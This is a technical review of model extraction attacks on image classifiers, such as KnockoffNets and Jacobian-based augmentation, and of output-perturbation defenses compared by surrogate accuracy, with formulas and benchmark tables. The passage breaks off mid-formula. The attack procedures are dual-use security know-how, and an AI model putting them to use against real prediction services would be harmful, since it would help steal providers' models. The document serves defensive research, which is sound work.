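# Perturbation and detection defenses against model extraction, compared by surrogate accuracy

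## What is model extraction, and how is a stolen copy scored?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack in which someone copies a machine learning model without seeing its code, parameters or training data. The attacker needs only ordinary customer access to a prediction interface, usually a paid web service, that takes an input and returns the model's answer. The attacker sends many inputs and trains a second model on the answers. This copy behaves much like the original, and the attacker can use it without paying for each query. The original is called the target model and the copy is called the surrogate, though papers also call the target the victim, teacher or oracle, and the surrogate the clone, knockoff or student.

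A good classifier is expensive to build because its owner has to gather and label data, often with the help of experts, search for training settings that work, and pay for the computation. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers, gives two reasons for stealing one. The attacker can use the copy in place of the service, avoiding its fees and daily caps. The attacker can also inspect every parameter of the copy on their own machine and use it to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make the original model misclassify them.

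An attacker can recover the exact parameters of very simple models. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016 for logistic regression by treating each of the model's answers as an equation and solving the system, using one to four queries per parameter. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, extended exact recovery to neural networks, but they list scaling it up as an open problem. Attacks on large image classifiers therefore produce an approximate copy, whose quality has to be measured.

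### The attack step by step

The attacker collects inputs, such as photographs, sends them to the target model, and stores each input with the answer it gets back. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these pairs, as one would train a classifier on human-labelled examples. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) writes the stored set as {(xᵢ, f_t(xᵢ))} for i = 1 to B, where f_t is the target model and B is the query budget, the number of queries the attacker can make. Training adjusts the surrogate f_s until its outputs on these inputs are close to the stored answers. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct labels, because the target model's answers serve as labels.

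The target model can answer a query with a soft label or a hard label. A soft label gives a probability for every class, so a blurry photo might get 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and small remainders for the other classes. A hard label gives only the top class, "cat". Soft labels give the copy more information to train on, since they also include the probability the target model assigned to "dog".

Some attacks repeat this loop. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a general procedure in which the attacker trains a first surrogate on a small batch of answers, uses it to construct new inputs, queries the target model with them, and retrains on the enlarged set until the query budget runs out. Attackers have reason to keep that budget small, because queries cost money and a long run of unusual ones may draw attention.

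The attacker's prior knowledge differs from paper to paper, which matters when comparing their results. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and training settings and reuses them for the surrogate. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, assume an attacker who knows neither, nor what the output classes stand for. In both papers, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and has little or no access to images like those the owner used to train the target model.

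### Where the queries come from

An attacker without the training images cannot practically try every possible input. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) points out that an input with M components, each of which can take K values, has K^M possibilities. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel therefore has 256^3072. In the same paper, surrogates trained on the target model's answers to Gaussian noise failed to learn, probably because noise does not represent the inputs that the target model was built to classify.

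So the attacker needs inputs with some structure from another source. These will mostly be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the owner's training data for the target model. They can be real pictures of other things or synthetic pictures.

In KnockoffNets, the attack of Orekondy and colleagues, the attacker queries the target model with real images drawn at random from a large public collection, ignoring any labels they carry. A classifier of bird species may receive photographs of furniture, but its answers still carry information about how it divides up the space of images. Orekondy and colleagues found that this produces a good copy even when the surrogate has a different architecture, and put the price of a reasonable copy of one image analysis service at as little as $30. They also tried a version that learns which images to query next, which Sadeghzadeh and colleagues leave out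 because it gains very little. KnockoffNets is still a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it too, but draws the attacker's queries from a fifth of the same dataset that supplies the training data, which makes the attack much easier than in the original setting.

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), the attack of Papernot and colleagues, makes synthetic inputs out of a few real ones. The attacker starts with a small seed set of suitable images, for instance ten of each digit for a digit classifier, gets labels for them from the target model, and trains a first surrogate. Each new input is then

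x′ = x + λ · sign(J),

where x is an image already in the set, J is the derivative of the surrogate's output for that image's label with respect to every pixel, and λ is a small fixed step. Put in words, the attacker shifts each pixel slightly, in a direction that changes the surrogate's output, and asks the target model what it makes of the shifted image. In the original version every round doubles the set. The random-target variant of Juuti and colleagues, which the HODA paper calls JBRAND, pushes an image towards a randomly chosen other class in several small steps; in the HODA experiments each image yields three such offspring, after five steps each.

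Papernot and colleagues state that JBDA is meant to trace the target model's decision boundaries with few queries, not to produce an accurate surrogate. The aim is for adversarial examples made on the surrogate to fool the original too, and a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. But *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on another defense, notes that such copies have much lower classification accuracy than those from other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adds that Jacobian-based extraction succeeds only on small datasets. A defense that keeps JBDA's surrogate accuracy low has therefore not achieved much. The same 2023 paper describes two further attacks, MAZE and DFME, in which a generative network creates the queries from scratch. These attacks need millions of queries, while KnockoffNets needs thousands.

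Providers have two main kinds of defense. A perturbation-based defense changes the answers so that a surrogate trained on them is worse. The Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM, 2021) has the same aim, but works by giving discontinuous predictions on OOD inputs. A detection-based defense, such as HODA, leaves the answers unchanged and inspects the queries, flagging queries or accounts that look like extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the measures open to cloud providers, under the names output perturbation and query monitoring. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues points out that detection alone does not protect the model, because the owner still has to act to stop the theft.

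### Accuracy and fidelity

Surrogate accuracy is the share of held-out examples from the target model's own task that the surrogate classifies correctly. For a surrogate f_s and examples x with true label y, this is the probability P(f_s(x) = y). The test examples don't depend on the attacker's queries, so a surrogate of a bird classifier is tested on birds even if it learned from pictures of furniture.

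Fidelity compares the surrogate's labels with the target model's labels instead of the true ones. It is the share of held-out examples on which the two models agree, P(f_s(x) = f_t(x)). A mistake that the surrogate shares with the target lowers its accuracy but raises its fidelity. According to Jagielski and colleagues, a thief who wants a working classifier cares about accuracy, while someone preparing further attacks on the original cares about fidelity.

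Papers also report normalised accuracy, the surrogate's accuracy divided by the target model's. This makes results on easy and hard tasks somewhat more comparable, but readers have to check whether a given figure is raw or normalised. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey of attacks on cloud-hosted networks, warns that it contains both.

Benign accuracy, finally, is the accuracy that ordinary users get from the defended target model. No surrogate score means much without it. A provider who answered every query at random would reduce any surrogate to guesswork, and would also have no customers. (For a detector, which leaves the answers as they are, the corresponding cost is the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary users whom it wrongly flags.)

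A copy's accuracy and fidelity must be close when the target model is accurate. On examples the target gets right, the copy is correct exactly when it agrees with the target, so the two scores can differ only because of examples the target gets wrong. For a target with 94.36% accuracy, the gap is at most 5.64 percentage points, and in practice it is much smaller.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained two target models with ResNet18, a common image network architecture, one on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. These benchmark datasets each contain 60,000 small colour photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The researchers ran four attacks on each undefended model, using 50,000 queries per attack. One version of the KnockoffNets attack queried the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 training images and the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images. The other version used TinyImageNet, which has 200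 classes.

| Target model | Attack | Accuracy, soft labels | Fidelity, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Fidelity, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (94.36%) | JBDA | 41.00% | 41.16% | 34.57% | 34.86% |
| | JBRAND | 43.33% | 43.63% | 34.35% | 34.45% |
| | KnockoffNets, CIFAR-100 images | 79.86% | 81.36% | 66.88% | 67.98% |
| | KnockoffNets, TinyImageNet | 78.86% | 80.18% | 71.29% | 72.43% |
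| CIFAR-100 (76.38%) | JBDA | 16.44% | 16.90% | 8.62% | 8.91% |
| | JBRAND | 18.78% | 19.13% | 8.07% | 8.29% |
| | KnockoffNets, CIFAR-10 images | 51.09% | 54.59% | 23.20% | 24.72% |
| | KnockoffNets, TinyImageNet | 60.36% | 64.90% | 32.88% | 34.58% |

Fidelity is slightly higher than accuracy in every row, so the surrogates repeat the target model's mistakes somewhat more often than they correct them. The difference is at most 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 but reaches 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, where the target model is wrong on almost a quarter of the test images. Both measures rank the attacks in almost the same order.

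KnockoffNets with soft labels reaches 85% of the CIFAR-10 target model's accuracy when it uses CIFAR-100 images, and 67% of the CIFAR-100 target model's accuracy when it uses CIFAR-10 images. With TinyImageNet images, the CIFAR-100 figure rises to 79%. CIFAR-10 images probably do worse because they show only ten kinds of object, which is too little variety to test a 100-class classifier thoroughly.

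### The price of a hard label

The larger effect in the table comes from returning hard labels instead of soft ones. Without the probabilities, the accuracy of KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images falls 13 points, from 79.86% to 66.88%. On CIFAR-100, it falls by more than half, from 51.09% to 23.20%.

Returning only the top class, or hard label, leaves benign accuracy unchanged and harms only customers who use the probabilities, such as a clinic that sends doubtful cases to a specialist. Because this requires no defense in the usual sense, hard labels are the natural baseline for any perturbation-based defense. If a paper reports that its method lowers the surrogate accuracy of KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 67%, the method has done about as much as removing the probabilities would have. If a defense alters the probabilities but always keeps the correct top class, the attacker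 can discard the probabilities and train on the labels alone, so such a defense cannot push a sensible attacker's surrogate accuracy below the hard-label score.

The other end of the scale is the accuracy of random guessing. This is 10% on CIFAR-10, because its test set has ten equally frequent classes, and 1% on CIFAR-100. A surrogate accuracy of 12% therefore means an attack almost completely failed on CIFAR-10 but had modest success on CIFAR-100. In the KnockoffNets example above, an attacker who receives only hard labels keeps 81% of the gain over chance that soft labels give on CIFAR-10, but only 44% on CIFAR-100.

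The loss in surrogate accuracy from using hard labels varies, however, and published findings can seem contradictory. Juuti and colleagues concluded that class labels suffice for high surrogate accuracy and that probabilities mainly help adversarial examples transfer to the target model. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers and reports that every paper comparing the two found probabilities better. It also tabulates a result from *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), in which a surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier, built with 100,000 queries from outside the target model's domain, reached 88.2% accuracy from probabilities and 53.6% from labels.

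Differences in the queries probably explain much of the disagreement. The attacker in Juuti and colleagues' work starts from natural samples of each class. When a query shows a cat, the label "cat" gives most of the useful information about it. But when a query shows a lamp and the target model has only animal and vehicle classes, the top class is nearly arbitrary, and the useful information is in how the model spreads probability over the other classes. If this is right, the hard-label baseline has to come from the same experiment as the defense under test, with the same queries, not from another paper.

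### What else moves the score

*Attackers Can Do Better* is the most systematic study of what a surrogate's score depends on. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three target models on CIFAR-10: a small network called SimpleNet with about 5 million parameters (91.76% accuracy), a ResNet-34 with about 21 million parameters trained from scratch (93.61%), and a second ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs (97.14%). They ran 180 configurations of the attack against each target, using only hard labels. They varied the surrogate's architecture, the number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000), the method for selecting queries, and the source of the images, which was CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a more difficult collection on the same subject matter), or the image generator Stable Diffusion. They tested every surrogate on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

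Here are some of the surrogate accuracies against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with randomly selected queries:

| Surrogate | Query images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 50.41% | 79.55% | 90.45% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 | 82.31% | 92.01% | 95.29% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 | 79.35% | 91.91% | 96.67% |
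| ResNet-18, pre-trained | CINIC-10 | 71.32% | 84.83% | 89.43% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | Generated | 66.06% | 73.72% | 77.10% |

The query budget matters most when it is small. Architecture matters less than one might expect, provided the network can handle the task. At 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet beats the larger one, even though the larger one has the same architecture as the target model. At 45,000 queries, the larger one wins. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the attacker should choose a surrogate suited to the available data and not worry about matching the target model.

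Either size or lack of pre-training could explain SimpleNet's low accuracy at 1,000 queries, since it is the smallest of the three networks and the only one trained from scratch. Lack of pre-training is the more plausible cause of a 30-point gap with so few queries, because a network that already recognises edges, fur and wheels needs few examples to learn ten classes. The experiments in HODA also point to pre-training. They used target models built from ImageNet weights, one for 200 bird species and one for 256 kinds of common object. With 50,000 ImageNet queries and soft labels, KnockoffNets reached 59.3% against the bird model's 73.7% (80% of the target's accuracy) and 72.2% against the object model's 77.2% (94%), although both tasks have more classes than CIFAR-100. The 2021 survey of cloud-hosted networks also reports that KnockoffNets works across architectures, provided both models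 are pre-trained.

A mismatch in pre-training can also reduce how often the surrogate agrees with its target. A SimpleNet surrogate trained on 45,000 generated images agreed on 68.34% of test images with the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but on only 51.01% with the pre-trained ResNet-34.

In the table, genuine CIFAR-10 images gave a surrogate accuracy 18 points higher than generated ones at 45,000 queries. Active learning, in which the attacker queries the images that would most improve the current surrogate, recovers some of this difference. With 10,000 generated images, it brought the ResNet-18 surrogate to 78.51% accuracy, compared with 73.72% for random selection. Earlier attacks with synthetic images and hard labels often used millions of queries to reach similar accuracy, although two of them reached 84.51% and 87.93% with 8 million queries each.

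A surrogate can be more accurate than its target model. The pre-trained ResNet-34 in the table scored 96.67%, while the target that supplied all its labels scored 93.61%, a normalised accuracy of 103%. To explain this, Oliynyk and colleagues split the test images by whether the target classified them correctly. The surrogate reproduced 98.44% of the target's correct answers but only 21.13% of its wrong ones. Wrong labels follow no pattern that is easy to learn, so a well pre-trained network does not reproduce most of them. This is also why the surrogate's fidelity, 93.50%, was lower than its accuracy.

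There is good evidence that fidelity tends to rise with the target model's accuracy. From results like these, the authors infer that this accuracy also acts as a limit on fidelity, but an exact copy of a bad model would have 100% fidelity, and in their own data a ResNet-34 surrogate agrees with SimpleNet on 91.95% of test images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. Fidelity stays below 100% because training is partly random. Jagielski and colleagues showed that nondeterminism in the graphics processor is enough to prevent two training runs from producing identical models, and *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which an attacker with all the training data and hyperparameters reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

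Surrogate accuracy can vary widely with the attack set-up. With hard labels and a budget of 45,000 to 50,000 queries, a CIFAR-10 surrogate scores 66.88% in HODA, where it starts from scratch and learns from CIFAR-100 images, and 96.67% in *Attackers Can Do Better*, where it starts from ImageNet weights and learns from CIFAR-10 images. This gap of about 30 points is larger than the entire effect of withholding probabilities in HODA's CIFAR-10 experiments. The 96.67% surrogate even outperforms its target model, but part of its accuracy came from the prediction interface and part from ImageNet, and the score does not separate the two. A drop in surrogate accuracy is therefore evidence about a defense only if the defended and undefended runs use the same budget, images, architecture and starting weights.

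The attacker may not know the surrogate's accuracy either. Measuring it requires test images from the target model's task, and an attacker who has only generated images can test only on more generated images. In the last row of the table, the surrogate with 45,000 queries scored 95.08% on the attacker's own validation images but 77.10% on CIFAR-10. With CINIC-10, the surrogate scored lower on the attacker's validation images (71.02%) than on CIFAR-10 (89.43%).

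Oliynyk and colleagues also tested two defenses, one that perturbs inputs and one that perturbs outputs. Their target models return only hard labels, so a defense can interfere only by returning a different class, which harms ordinary users. When the defenses were allowed to change about 1% of answers, the surrogate in most cases lost no more than one point. They conclude that no current preventive defense stops label-only attacks on image classifiers. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from two methods, but the difficulty they found is general. A provider can hide the probabilities without lowering benign accuracy, but every perturbation after that lowers it.

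## How do output perturbations spoil the attacker's training data?

Most perturbation-based defenses try to give customers more information than hard labels would. The provider still returns a probability for every class, but alters the values. Whether this hurts the surrogate depends on how the altered probabilities affect a single training step.

### One training step on a false answer

The usual measure of the mismatch between the surrogate's prediction and the returned answer is the cross-entropy loss,

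L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ,

where yₖ is the returned probability of class k and pₖ is the surrogate's own. A neural network computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each class, known as logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, and training moves against the gradient, in the direction y − p. Each step therefore raises the score of every class to which the answer gives more probability than the surrogate does, and lowers the score of every class to which it gives less.

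Suppose the target model's true answer to a query in a three-class task is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and the untrained surrogate predicts one third for each class. Training on this answer moves the surrogate's logits in the direction (0.367, −0.133, −0.233), so the logit for class 1 rises and the logit for class 3 falls the most.

Now suppose the provider returns (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) instead. The direction becomes (0.117, −0.183, 0.067). Class 1 still goes up, but by less, and class 3 goes up when it should have gone down most. The new step is 60 degrees away from the right direction and half as long, so the surrogate makes a quarter of the progress it would have made in the right direction.

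The perturbation also distorts the probabilities that customers receive. The usual measure of this distortion is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities, which can be at most 2. Here it is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.60. The top label is still class 1, so the change doesn't affect customers who only want to know the class, but it misleads those who treat an answer differently at 45% than at 70%.

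The attacker can also keep only the top label. The surrogate then trains on (1, 0, 0), and its logits move in a direction only 9 degrees off the correct one, so the perturbation has almost no effect. To prevent this, the provider would have to return a wrong top label, such as with (0.35, 0.15, 0.50), at an L1 distance of 0.80. That answer turns the training step by 94 degrees, or by 129 degrees if the attacker keeps only the label. But an honest customer who sends the same image also gets the wrong class.

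*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) sorts defenses by whether they can change the model's top label. Accuracy-preserving defenses never change it, while accuracy-constrained defenses may change it for some inputs, as long as benign accuracy stays above a threshold that the provider sets.

### Keeping the top label

Reverse sigmoid, an early defense that aims to preserve accuracy, comes from Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. It replaces each probability yⱼ with

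ŷⱼ = α · [yⱼ − β · (s(γ · s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − ½)],

where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function and s⁻¹ is its inverse. β controls the size of the change, γ controls the shape of the curve, and α rescales the results so that they sum to one. The formula takes something away from probabilities above one half and adds something to those below.

Near 0 and 1, the perturbed probability falls as the true probability rises. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.79 before rescaling, while 0.99 becomes 0.78. Two different true values can therefore give the same returned value, so the attacker can't simply invert the formula.

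Lee and colleagues tested reverse sigmoid on five image datasets and a collection of film reviews. The attacker had unlabelled examples from the same source as the owner's training data and could make 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, the defense cut the surrogate's fidelity from 82% to 40% and benign accuracy from 75% to 73%, so the owner lost about 0.05 points of benign accuracy for each point of fidelity removed. On the other five datasets, benign accuracy was unchanged to the nearest point.

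However, the distortion was large. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each of the ten probabilities was off by 0.17 on average, which makes an L1 distance of 1.7 out of a possible 2. The paper gives an average error of 0.48 for CIFAR-10, which cannot be right because ten errors of that size would add up to 4.8. The method also sometimes changes the top label. On CIFAR-10, the defended model agreed with the undefended one on only 85% of test images. Benign accuracy still held up, presumably because many of the changed answers had been wrong before.

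An attacker who kept only the top label still reached 78% fidelity on CIFAR-10, close to the 82% without a defense. This took all 19,200 queries, whereas an attacker with the true probabilities needed 4,800 to reach the same fidelity. Lee and colleagues' stated aim was only to force the attacker to discard the probabilities, but a provider can do that without reverse sigmoid by returning only hard labels. Reverse sigmoid does still give customers probabilities, but at an L1 distance of 1.7, these have little to do with the true ones.

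### Choosing answers by their effect on the gradient

Reverse sigmoid applies one curve to every answer. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) takes a more direct approach, calculating for each query which false answer would mislead the surrogate most.

Their method extends the three-class example from the logits to all of the surrogate's parameters. Let G be a matrix with one row per class, where row k is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of class k fastest. Training on the true answer y moves the parameters in the direction Gᵀy, and training on a false answer ỹ moves them in the direction Gᵀỹ. The defense looks for the ỹ that maximises the angle between these directions while keeping the L1 distance between y and ỹ within a budget ε. The researchers call this maximising angular deviation, or MAD.

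An exact solution is hard to find, so the defense uses a shortcut. It considers only the answers that assign probability 1 to a single class and picks the one whose direction is furthest from the true direction. It then blends that answer with the true one until the distortion reaches ε. For the example's logits, with ε = 0.60, it picks (0, 0, 1), moves a third of the way there from the true answer, and returns (0.47, 0.13, 0.40). The provider can't see the attacker's network, so it has to compute G on a stand-in. A stand-in with random, untrained weights worked best.

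Orekondy and colleagues attacked six image classifiers with KnockoffNets and three Jacobian-based attacks, using 50,000 queries each. On MNIST, their perturbation lowered the accuracy of the KnockoffNets surrogate from 99.1% to 69.8% while reducing benign accuracy by less than one point. On CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species, it lowered surrogate accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% while reducing benign accuracy by two points. Ordinary random noise had to reduce benign accuracy by tens of points to bring a surrogate below 70%.

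In real networks, the gradient turns less than in the example. Even when the defense used the exact parameters of the attacker's network, perturbing the outputs by an L1 distance of about 1 turned the gradient of a CIFAR-10 surrogate by only 24.9 degrees on average. Training slows down at that angle but still makes progress. The average angle exceeded 90 degrees only at the maximum distance of 2, where the surrogate got worse as it trained.

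Orekondy and colleagues also built an accuracy-preserving version of MAD. As expected, it failed on CIFAR-10, where an attacker who trained on top labels alone recovered up to the full undefended accuracy. Against the accuracy-constrained version, training on top labels was still the attacker's best option, better than changing the architecture or querying each image several times, but it left the surrogate 9 points short of undefended accuracy.

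Those 9 points are a real gain, because in the same set-up hard labels alone lower KnockoffNets' surrogate accuracy by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. But on the bird classifier, hard labels lower it by up to 23.4 points, as much as MAD does, without the two-point loss in benign accuracy.

MAD is also slow because it needs a separate gradient calculation for every class. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) avoids this by solving a simpler problem called gradient redirection. The method fixes a direction z in advance, then chooses the answer ỹ that pushes the surrogate furthest along z by maximising the inner product ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩ within the same L1 budget.

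This expression equals ỹᵀ(Gz), so each class has a single value, its entry in Gz, and the best answer gives as much probability as possible to the class with the highest value. The algorithm adds ε/2 to that class's probability, or less if its probability reaches 1 first. It takes the same amount from the classes with the lowest values, emptying one before moving to the next. If class 3 has the highest value in the example and class 2 the lowest, a budget of 0.60 turns (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) into (0.60, 0, 0.40). Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other answer within the budget does better. Computing the values takes about as long as three extra runs of the stand-in network, regardless of the number of classes.

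The full defense, GRAD², sets every entry of z to 1. This direction is arbitrary, but it is the same for every query, so the pushes add up instead of cancelling out. GRAD² also trains the stand-in on the attacker's own queries. This makes the defense stronger, but the set-up is optimistic because, in the experiments, the stand-in has seen the whole query set before the defense answers any of it. A real service has to answer the first query before the rest arrive.

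Mazeika and colleagues then let the attacker train on only the top labels of the perturbed answers. In most settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this produced a worse surrogate than training on the perturbed probabilities, and it helped the attacker only where the perturbation was strong. They count this as robustness, but it also means that in most settings the provider would have been better protected by returning only labels. The argument for GRAD² therefore depends on customers needing the probabilities.

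### Wrong answers for unusual inputs only

Both MAD and GRAD² alter every answer. *Prediction Poisoning* presents this as a strength, because a defense that treats each query separately works the same however many accounts the attacker uses. *D-ADD* points out the drawback that ordinary customers also get altered answers, so the provider has to keep the alterations small.

Adaptive Misinformation, the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, gives false answers only to queries that look OOD. It recognises them by the target model's confidence, which tends to be lower on such queries. The returned answer is

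y′ = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ))).

Here f is the target model, y_max is the highest probability in its answer, τ is a confidence threshold, and f̂ is a second network. The owner trains f̂ on the same data as f, but trains it to give the correct class a low probability. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1000, which makes the formula switch almost completely from one network to the other at the threshold. With τ at 0.80, a query with confidence 0.81 gets f's answer almost unchanged, while one with confidence 0.79 gets an answer almost entirely from f̂. They also train f to give low-confidence answers on unrelated images, so that the two kinds of query are easier to tell apart.

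The provider sets the threshold τ. Raising it catches more of the attacker's queries, but also more queries from customers whose images happen to be difficult. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested four image classifiers against KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries and against JBDA. They report that the defense lowers surrogate accuracy by up to 40 points while lowering benign accuracy by less than half a point. In their most striking comparison, on the Flowers-17 dataset, the surrogate reached 14.3% accuracy under Adaptive Misinformation and 63.6% under MAD, but both defenses had lowered benign accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%.

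In the same experiments, Kariyappa and Qureshi raised MAD's perturbation until the defended model got every test image wrong, but surrogates for MNIST and Flowers-17 still reached about 50% accuracy. They attribute this to a correlation between MAD's answers and the true ones, which a surrogate can learn from even when the top class is wrong. The answers of f̂ have no such correlation with those of f.

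Under Adaptive Misinformation, keeping only the top label makes a KnockoffNets attacker's surrogate worse, because the misinformation has a false top label too. JBDA did benefit from keeping only the top label at some settings, and in those cases Adaptive Misinformation was about as good as MAD or slightly better.

The benign accuracy in these tests probably overstates how well the method would serve real customers. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so they include few of the blurred or badly framed photographs that real customers send. A customer who sends one would be worse off than with an ordinary model's unsure answer, because f̂ is designed to give wrong answers. An attacker who can find images similar to the training images also gets mostly true answers.

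### The four methods at equal cost

Each paper used its own target models and attacks, so the figures above are not comparable with one another. Mazeika and colleagues tested all four methods in the same set-up, with random noise as a reference. The table shows the surrogate accuracy that KnockoffNets reached against each defense (100 minus the published error rate) when the defense was allowed to lower benign accuracy by one point, or to change the outputs by an average L1 distance of 0.5. The attacker queried the CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images and the CIFAR-100 model with CIFAR-10 images.

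| Defense | CIFAR-10, 1 point of benign accuracy | CIFAR-10, L1 of 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 1 point of benign accuracy | CIFAR-100, L1 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.8% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Random noise | 87.8% | 88.9% | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Reverse sigmoid | – | 88.9% | – | 49.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 87.3% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 38.8% |
| MAD | 84.9% | 88.5% | 47.8% | 48.0% |
| GRAD² | 82.5% | 83.0% | 44.8% | 43.2% |

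Reverse sigmoid has no entry for benign accuracy because it barely changes top labels until the L1 distance exceeds 1. Mazeika and colleagues consider outputs perturbed that much useless to customers. At a distance of 0.5, reverse sigmoid does no better than random noise.

On CIFAR-10, GRAD² loses 0.14 points of benign accuracy for each point of surrogate accuracy it removes, MAD loses 0.20 and Adaptive Misinformation loses 0.40. On CIFAR-100, the losses are 0.09, 0.13 and 0.32. These ratios are much higher than the best ones in the original papers, and they rise quickly. When GRAD² gives up five points of benign accuracy on CIFAR-10, it removes only 12.2 points of surrogate accuracy, a ratio of 0.41.

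The ranking of the methods also varies. On the bird classifier, with photographs of everyday objects as queries and a one-point loss of benign accuracy, Adaptive Misinformation lowered surrogate accuracy by 23.4 points and GRAD² by 16.6. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker used ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, Adaptive Misinformation lowered it by 1.4 points and GRAD² by 7.4, as one would expect if Adaptive Misinformation depends on queries looking out-of-distribution (OOD).

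### Mixing the classes with a fixed matrix

These comparisons date from 2022. Later designs mainly made the perturbation cheaper to compute, and they face stronger attacks.

The most elegant of them is a noise transition matrix, which Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2024. Their defense, EMMA, multiplies every answer by a fixed table T, with one row and one column per class:

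ỹ = f(x) · T.

Row j of the matrix sets how the probability of class j is spread over all classes, and each row sums to one. With the rows (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), the true answer (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.44, 0.21, 0.35). The provider does all the difficult computation in advance, so answering a query takes one extra multiplication and no gradient computation. Wu and colleagues show that training a surrogate on such answers is much like training it on data in which some examples are mislabelled.

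To find a good matrix, they alternate between two players. A stand-in for the attacker's network takes a training step on the perturbed answers. The defense then adjusts T to reduce the loss

λ · [−log ỹₖ] + (1 − λ) · [−log(1 − gₖ)],

where k is the class that the target model originally predicted, ỹₖ is the probability that the perturbed answer gives it, and gₖ is the probability that the stand-in gives it. The first term keeps the original class likely in the answers that customers see. The second rewards a matrix that makes the stand-in doubt that class. The factor λ sets the balance between them, and so the price in benign accuracy.

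One of the resulting matrices, for CIFAR-10, had a noise rate of 77%, yet benign accuracy fell by only 2.35 points. The drop was small because each class keeps the largest share of its own probability, so a confident answer usually keeps its top label.

Wu and colleagues repeated the KnockoffNets comparison with slightly different networks. For one point of benign accuracy, the surrogate accuracies were:

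| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.17% | 51.95% | 48.93% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 77.10% | 39.82% | 26.17% |
| MAD | 80.57% | 36.56% | 37.16% |
| GRAD² | 77.42% | 41.21% | 35.69% |
| EMMA | 61.79% | 28.01% | 19.10% |

EMMA loses about 0.04 points of benign accuracy for each point of surrogate accuracy it removes on the two CIFAR tasks, and 0.03 on CUB200. Its advantage shrinks when the attacker has images like those the target model was trained on. In that case, on CIFAR-10, it removes 7.7 points for one point of benign accuracy lost, compared with 4.5 for GRAD². The older methods also rank differently than they did in the 2022 comparison. Adaptive Misinformation now slightly outperforms GRAD² on CIFAR-10, and MAD outperforms both on CIFAR-100.

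EMMA's CIFAR-10 results need caution because two of its experiments give inconsistent surrogate accuracies. In the main comparison, the surrogate reaches 61.79% with a one-point loss in benign accuracy and 52.91% with a two-point loss. In a second experiment with the same queries, it reaches only 32.41% with a loss of about 1.5 points. Runs in the second experiment varied by ±7.54 points, which is too little to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

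The attackers in the main comparison train on the full probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how well a label-only attacker would do. EMMA, an accuracy-constrained defense, may work better against a label-only attacker than reverse sigmoid did. OOD queries often get low-confidence predictions, and the matrix can change the top label of a low-confidence prediction more easily than that of a confident one.

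Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, turned to data-free attacks, in which a generative network invents the queries. Their perturbation, called deceptive predictions, is the simplest of all. It adds the same number r to every probability and rescales:

p″ₖ = (pₖ + r) / (1 + K · r),

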